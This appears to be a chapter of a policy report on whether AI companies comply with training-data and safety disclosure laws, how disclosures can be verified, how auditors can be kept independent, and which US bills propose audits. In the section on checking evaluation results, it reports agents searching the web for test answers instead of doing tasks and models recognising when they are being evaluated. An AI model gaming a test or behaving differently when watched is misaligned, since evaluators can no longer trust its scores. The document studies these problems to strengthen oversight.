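Clinical-trial reporting is the best guide to how many companies will file the EU's training-data summary. Both rules set a deadline, provide a standard form, and allow large fines that regulators have been slow to impose. The trial record suggests that most companies will file, many of them late, and that a minority of documents will stay missing until someone pays a fine. The AI Accountability Lab found summaries for 63% of the models on its list in early December 2026. The similarity to the 63.8% for trials in 2019 is a coincidence, since the two figures cover very different periods and ways of counting.

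The comparison with trial sponsors is less accurate for individual companies. The most experienced sponsors were by far the most reliable, but Google alone accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries. The comparison also gives too favorable a picture of the summaries' content, because reviewers at the National Library of Medicine check the quality of trial results before they appear on the registry, while an AI company posts its summary on its own website without any such review.

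The hiring law is a better guide to compliance with California's training-data law, AB 2013, at least among little-known developers. A start-up that adapts another company's model must decide for itself whether the change is big enough to count. If it decides the change is too small, it posts nothing, and no register shows that anything is missing. We should expect the same null compliance from these developers. The hiring law is a poor guide to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which all filed within about two weeks of the deadline.

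The hiring law also resembles SB 53 in leaving companies a lot of choice about how to test their systems. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. SB 53 leaves such decisions to the developer, which doesn't have to use an outside auditor. If AI companies behave like New York employers, nearly all the results they publish will be reassuring. OpenAI's public rating of GPT-6 Astra as "critical" for cybersecurity already counts against this prediction. However, such a rating may embarrass a company less than a finding of bias in a hiring tool would, because the rating also advertises how capable the model is. The 5% filing rate shouldn't carry over either, since SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of large, closely watched companies.

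The journals remain the closest comparison for small developers that want to be open, such as the Swiss AI Initiative. These developers have less to hide and fewer lawyers, and they are more likely to leave something out by mistake.

### The case against all these comparisons

These laws may not be typical. Researchers are more likely to study a disclosure law when it seems to be failing, so the published record probably makes disclosure laws look worse than they are. Enforcement of both laws was also weak for most of the period studied. They therefore offer some evidence of what will happen if the AI Office does little, but not of what will happen if it fines a large company next year.

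There are also very few AI companies, so one company's decision can affect the overall compliance rate much more than one sponsor's decision affects an average over 4,209 trials. If Google's lawyers changed their minds, nearly a third of the missing EU summaries could appear within a week.

Delay also matters more for AI disclosures than for clinical trial results. A trial result that arrives two years late can still help a doctor choose a treatment, but if a model's summary is two years late, the company might have already replaced the model several times. Counting that summary as "eventually filed" would overstate the company's compliance.

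Finally, disclosing hiring audits or trial results did not carry the kind of copyright risk that AI companies face, and that risk could change even if the disclosure rules stay the same. Naming a website will carry little risk if courts decide that companies may train on anything they can lawfully read on the web. If courts decide the opposite, a full list of websites could show whom a company has to compensate.

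## How AI disclosures could be checked independently

Anyone can check online whether an AI company has published a disclosure and answered every question in it. Checking whether the answers are true is much harder, because most of the evidence is on the company's servers. A checker can demand that evidence under legal powers, look for traces the company left elsewhere, or test the model.

### Presence and completeness

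To check that disclosures exist, an official needs a list of the models that require one. Neither the EU nor California publishes such a list. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create the first federal registry of frontier developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends a common format and a single website for all filings.

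A presence check is cheap but reveals nothing about quality. Microsoft's early document for Phi-4, which scored zero for crawled data, would have passed.

To check whether a disclosure is complete, a reviewer needs the published document and a rule specific enough to grade it against. The researchers who grade the EU summaries use 242 measures, but an official could start with a few simple ones, such as whether the company listed any domains. Even if each summary took a full working day, one person could check the 126 models on the AI Accountability Lab's list in about six months. An online form that rejected blank answers would save some of that work.

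The checker can detect a missing answer but not an incomplete one. If a company lists 19,999 domains and leaves out the one whose owner might sue, the list still looks complete.

### Inspecting the company's records

The AI Office has the legal power to evaluate a provider's model directly. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that Article 92 of the AI Act allows this if the documents the Office demands from the provider are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk. The Office can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

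An inspector could check a training-data summary against records such as lists of downloaded files, contracts with data suppliers, and the code that filtered the data. For example, the inspector could compare the provider's crawler records with its published list of top domains. The Commission has said that the Office won't check whether a provider trained on particular works, but this comparison wouldn't require it to.

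The inspector doesn't have to check every entry. Suppose 10% of the entries in a long list are false. The chance that one entry picked at random is true is 0.9, so the chance that 20 are all true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Checking 20 entries therefore finds at least one false one with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The length of the list hardly matters, provided it is much longer than the sample.

| Share of entries that are false | Chance of finding one in 20 checks | In 50 checks | In 100 checks |
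|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% | 99% | Over 99% |

These figures assume that the checker can always tell whether an entry is false. If she recognises only half the false entries she checks, her chance of catching at least one in 20 checks falls from 88% to 64%. If she has only the company's word to go on, her chance is zero, however many entries she checks.

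Sampling a published list also can't reveal what the company left off it. To find omissions, an inspector has to start from the company's internal records and check whether each source is on the list. Checking a random sample of those records works well if omissions are common, but it would probably miss a single one. If one of a company's 5,000 sources was a pirated library, a random sample of 20 would include it only 0.4% of the time. A tip from an employee would be far more useful in that case.

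Even simple sampling is hard to keep up, as food labeling shows. Shen and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for labels, later abandoned random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Those agencies employ many scientists and can measure vitamins in a laboratory, whereas few government agencies have much expertise in AI.

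Courts can also make a company disclose its records. Discovery revealed much of what the public knows about Anthropic's pirated books, and California's attorney general learned of losses of control that OpenAI hadn't made public. But discovery is slow and expensive. In November 2024, lawyers for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* told a court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers OpenAI provided, and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their results.

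The searchers also have to know what to look for, and Shen and colleagues warn that searching for exact strings of words will miss paraphrases, translations and copies with typing errors. Legal discovery also starts only after someone sues. To enforce California's training-data law through the state's unfair competition law, a copyright owner would have to show that she lost money because the company failed to disclose, which is harder than showing that it copied her work. She couldn't collect civil penalties either, so she would probably sue for copyright infringement instead.

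### Looking for traces outside the company

A website's own server log records the time of each request, the page requested, the internet address it came from and the name the visitor's software gave. A publisher that knows the name of an AI company's crawler can therefore count its visits at little cost and compare the count with the company's summary. In its lawsuit against Anthropic, Reddit alleged that its logs recorded more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots after Anthropic said it had blocked them from the site. Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims.

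A website's server logs are most useful for disproving a company's claim that it never crawled the site. They are weaker evidence of what the company trained on, because a crawler can give a false name, and the company can get the same pages from Common Crawl or a data supplier without visiting the site. A recorded visit doesn't prove that the company trained on the page either, since AI companies also send crawlers to fetch pages for users who ask a question.

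Researchers have also tried to detect training data from a model's behaviour, using a method called membership inference. It relies on a model's tendency to predict text from its training data slightly better than other text. The method requires no records from the company, but most tests need the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which companies often don't release.

Membership inference tests, which try to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, have high error rates. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several of these tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters. The models' training data were public, so they could check every result. In most settings, the tests barely beat random guessing. A model that sees an enormous collection only once during training retains little trace of most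 individual texts.

Suppose a test flags 2% of the articles a model trained on and 1% of those it didn't, and a newspaper runs it on 10,000 articles. The newspaper should expect about 200 flags if the model trained on all of them and about 100 if it trained on none. It can learn almost nothing about any one article from the test, and the total is informative only if the newspaper is sure the 1% rate is correct.

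The newspaper usually can't measure the test's false-alarm rate, because that requires similar articles that definitely weren't in the training data. The obvious candidates are articles it published after the company stopped collecting data, but these mention newer people and events, so a test can separate them from the old ones by topic alone. Duan and colleagues found that such differences explained some of the successes that other researchers had reported. Zhang, Das and colleagues concluded from the same difficulty that such tests can't prove that a company trained on someone's data (*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, 2024).

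One recommendation is to plant evidence in advance. A publisher could generate 1,000 random sentences, pick one at random, hide it on its website and keep the other 999 private. If a model later assigns the published sentence the highest probability of the 1,000, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 1,000, a false-alarm rate that a court could rely on. This method can't detect anything an AI company copied before the sentence was planted, and a company that filters out strange text may remove the sentence unintentionally.

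Models sometimes reproduce their training data. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce short passages covering about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, with at least a 50% chance of getting each one right. This is hard to explain unless the training data included the book or long extracts from it. But the same researchers found that the models had not memorised most of the books tested, so a model's failure to reproduce a book doesn't show that the company didn't train on it. Short matches are weaker evidence that a text was used because, as Shen and colleagues point out, models can sometimes complete a passage word for word when it wasn't in their training data.

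### Fingerprints and proofs of training

A cryptographic commitment lets an inspector who arrives two years after a model was trained check whether the company has altered its records. During training, the company runs each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprints. If anyone later alters a file, its fingerprint will no longer match the published one. The fingerprints take little computation to make and don't reveal what is in the files.

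They can't show that the company trained on those files, or that it used no others. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addressed that problem by introducing the idea of a "proof of training data". The developer gives a verifier the training code, the data in the order the model received them, and a series of saved snapshots of the model. The verifier picks a stretch between two snapshots, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the second snapshot. The verifier also tests whether each snapshot predicts the most recent data unusually well, because a model briefly overfits to data it has just trained on. The developer must commit in advance to the random numbers it will use, so that it can't search for a convenient set afterwards.

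Their procedures caught all the attacks known to have fooled proof of learning, an earlier scheme. But a verifier who repeats only a few stretches of training could miss a small batch of undisclosed data elsewhere, as could any inspector who checks only a sample. The verifier also has to see the data, which companies want to avoid.

Later researchers have worked on both the need to repeat the training and the secrecy of the data. Different computer chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest rerun can drift from the original. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, had the developer record certain rounding decisions, and reproduced the training of a small language model exactly on three types of chip. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, removed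 the need to show anyone the data. With their method, the developer produces a mathematical proof that it trained the model on the files it had committed to, and anyone can check the proof in a fraction of a second. Producing the proof took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Large language models have many thousands of times as many parameters and train for many steps, so the method was far from practical for them.

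Even a perfect proof would leave much of a summary unchecked. For example, a pirated book's fingerprint is as valid as a licensed book's, so someone would still have to examine the licence. Neither the EU's template nor California's training-data law calls for companies to publish fingerprints, although doing so would take little effort and make later inspections more reliable.

### Checking evaluation results

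Evaluation results are easier to check in one respect, because an outsider can repeat a test without the company's internal records. The outsider needs the questions, the same version of the model, and details such as how many attempts the model was allowed and which tools it had. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 tests of AI agents across nine models and nine sets of tasks for their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. This cost about $40,000, a very small sum for a large AI company but a noticeable expense for a university department.

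Independent reruns do turn up differences. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. The research group Epoch AI tested the version released the following April and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI's figure wasn't necessarily false, since its own test had used more computing power, an earlier version of the model and possibly a different selection of problems. But a customer who relied on that figure would have expected too much from the released model.

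Dangerous abilities are harder to retest. A company can't publish questions about making a biological weapon, and by the time outsiders can buy access to a model, the public can too. Some companies therefore let outside evaluators test models before release. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had four weeks with GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025, and could read some of the model's reasoning. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model, but METR had no way to check the answers. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. The evaluation was not independent as defined here, because METR needed OpenAI's permission to test the model and to publish, although this doesn't mean that OpenAI's staff changed the conclusions.

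A score can be reproducible and still misrepresent how a model behaves in use. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, in which case a rerun will reproduce a score that partly reflects memorization. Shen and colleagues note that an outsider can sometimes detect this from the model's behaviour but would need the training data to be sure. The model may also have found a shortcut. When Kapoor and colleagues read the records of their tests, they found agents searching the web for the test's answers instead of doing the task, which they could not have learned from the score alone.

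The most worrying possibility is that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. If a model acts more cautiously in tests, a second evaluator who reruns the same test will get the same reassuring result. Fresh questions and more realistic tests help, but to find out what a model does in use, an evaluator eventually has to look at records of that use, which belong to the company.

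### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative over two years for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 plants and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

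- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, not from the plant
- other engineers went back to some plants, without warning the auditor, and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. An unusual number of the original readings fell just below the limit, as we would expect if the auditors were making them up.

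Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a modest drop compared with the usual spread between plants), mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Many of the same audit firms worked under both systems, so better auditors can't explain the change. Random assignment, the common pool, the repeat visits and the bonus were all introduced together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

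This is stronger evidence than anything from the journals, none of which randomly chose which papers to check. It also suggests that an audit requirement can be worse than none if companies pick the auditor, because the false reports gave regulators a reason to leave polluters alone. New York's hiring law works much like the old Gujarat system, since employers choose and pay their own bias auditors.

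Some of the Gujarat design would transfer easily to AI. A regulator could collect fees from developers and pay auditors itself, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models and some of them already work for the developers. The repeat visits also depended on a smokestack giving the second engineer roughly the same reading as the first. Two competent AI evaluators can disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous, so a regulator would have more trouble telling an auditor who favoured the developer from one who chose a different test.

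### Proposals for testers and auditors

US politicians have proposed several ways to check AI developers, and they disagree mainly about whether the government or private firms should do the checking.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. Schatz's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes enforceable safety and security standards for the most advanced AI. The bill would set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require companies to share new models with the federal government before releasing them (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Five days later, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Warner has promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing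 AI safety bill*).

The bill would give a government checker access before the model's public release, when access is most useful. That access is currently voluntary. An executive order lets companies offer models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. An earlier Warner bill, the Secure AI Act, would make access compulsory but wouldn't let the government block a release or force a company to fix what testers found.

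Schatz also joined Chris Coons and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford, on a separate bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for some AI companies (Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework calls for continuous independent testing (Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Such testing would catch changes a company makes to a model after release, which a single test before release can't.

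In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have favoured private auditors. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that they had released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license "independent verification organizations" to audit the developers of frontier models. A developer that failed to report a hazard the auditors found could owe $1 million per violation. In July the two turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act (House of Representatives, 2026), which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

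California has already enacted a version of this idea. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent verification organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). These laws and the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may create a market for AI auditors before Congress decides whether it wants one.

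| Measure | Who would check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Schatz–Warner bill | Federal government, before release | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 |
| Coons–Britt bill | Federal Trade Commission | Announced in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Organisations designated by the state | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office and experts it appoints | In force since August 2026 |

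CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI has endorsed compulsory independent audits. Its support makes it harder to argue that audits are unworkable, but a company may also support an audit because it expects to pass. The details that mattered in Gujarat, such as who picks the auditor and whether anyone repeats the work, will be a better guide to how strict the system is than the number of companies that support it.

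### Cost, secrecy, capture and staff

Cost is the weakest objection to auditing the largest developers. A thorough evaluation is cheap compared with training an advanced model, and even inspecting training records would mostly take skilled people's time. The objection is much stronger for small developers, because an audit could cost more than their model. Shen and colleagues warn against a system that overburdens small companies without changing what large ones do. An audit rule could exempt small developers, as SB 53 mostly does.

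Critics of the House draft also argue that audits would endanger trade secrets. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes one complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and the data that developers would have to share. An auditor could work on a developer's premises and publish only a verdict, which would avoid the serious risk of copying training data onto a laptop. An economist who wanted to rerun his analysis of German pension records similarly had to go to the pension fund to do it. On-site inspection protects secrets better than a public summary does, so a company that objects to publishing its sources has less reason to object to an inspection. But the public has to trust the auditor, which makes capture more serious.

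Auditors can lose their independence without taking bribes, because a firm that finds too many problems may not be hired again and its staff may hope to work for the companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether the auditors are still independent of the AI industry. Those reports could expose a loss of independence, but paying auditors from a common pool, as in Gujarat, would remove one of its causes. A coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026) that audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently", and that the government should set the standards. If developers wrote the standards, they might set them low, and even an honest auditor could only confirm that a company had met them.

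Supporters of private auditors have interests too. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, comes from Fathom, the organisation that developed the idea of independent verification organisations. It argues that the public depends almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. The record so far largely supports that claim, but it doesn't follow that private firms are best placed to find out the rest.

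The shortage of skilled people is the hardest objection to answer. In May 2026, Christoph described the AI Office as badly understaffed for its task and said there were even fewer qualified evaluators outside it. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. An understaffed checker can make things worse if the law treats its silence as approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed US framework for this reason. Under that framework, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release, but a developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline, so how well the rule worked would depend on CAISI's staffing.

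The same document partly answers this. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government team could assess them all, perhaps faster and more independently than a private industry that doesn't exist yet. A small team could also have clerks check that disclosures are present and complete, and save its experts for inspections. That would work for five companies, but not for everyone who fine-tunes a model for the public in California. For those developers, regulators will probably have to rely on complaints.

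### When an accurate disclosure isn't enough

Shen and colleagues argue that even if regulators solved all these problems and every AI company published a complete and accurate summary, many people would still not get what lawmakers promised them. They call the first reason the specification gap, meaning that the law requires less information than is needed to achieve its purpose. For each purpose, they worked out the least a company would have to disclose and what it would take to verify that disclosure.

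| What someone wants to know | Least disclosure that would answer it | What verifying it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training data include personal information? | A general description | Access to the data, or complaints from people whose details the model revealed |
| Is my own book or name in it? | A yes-or-no search of the training data | Access to the data, to confirm that the search is honest |
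| Did the test questions leak into it? | The same kind of search | Access to the data, or hints from the model's test results |
| Did the company pay the people who labelled the data fairly? | Details of the workers and their pay | Complaints from workers, since customers can't check |

An illustrator who wants to know whether a company used her drawings needs a search tool that returns yes or no. No current law that Shen and colleagues examined requires one. The tool would have to recognise altered copies, and companies would object to the expense and to revealing so much about their data.

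Shen and colleagues' other main concern, which they call the impact gap, is that accurate information may not change what companies do. Few customers will read a long account of data sources, just as few home buyers absorb the dozens of forms that come with an American mortgage. Those who do read it may have no better option. If every model that writes good news copy was trained on copyrighted articles, a customer who disapproves can't switch to one that wasn't.

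Companies can also comply with disclosure rules in ways that defeat their purpose. When US food makers had to label sesame as an allergen, some began listing it on more products, because they were less likely to be penalized for listing it wrongly than for omitting it. An AI company could similarly list thousands of sources it barely used, or declare that any of its data may be under copyright, making the useful facts hard to find. An accuracy check might not catch this, because saying that data may be under copyright isn't false.

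Shen and colleagues therefore suggest writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else. Competitors can also scrutinise each other's claims. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola, arguing that the label on one of its drinks exaggerated how much pomegranate juice it contained, while the Federal Trade Commission was pursuing POM over POM's own health claims. A competitor has the money and expertise to test a suspicious claim, and a reason to publicise the result. But AI companies that all trained on much the same data may prefer not to challenge each other's disclosures.
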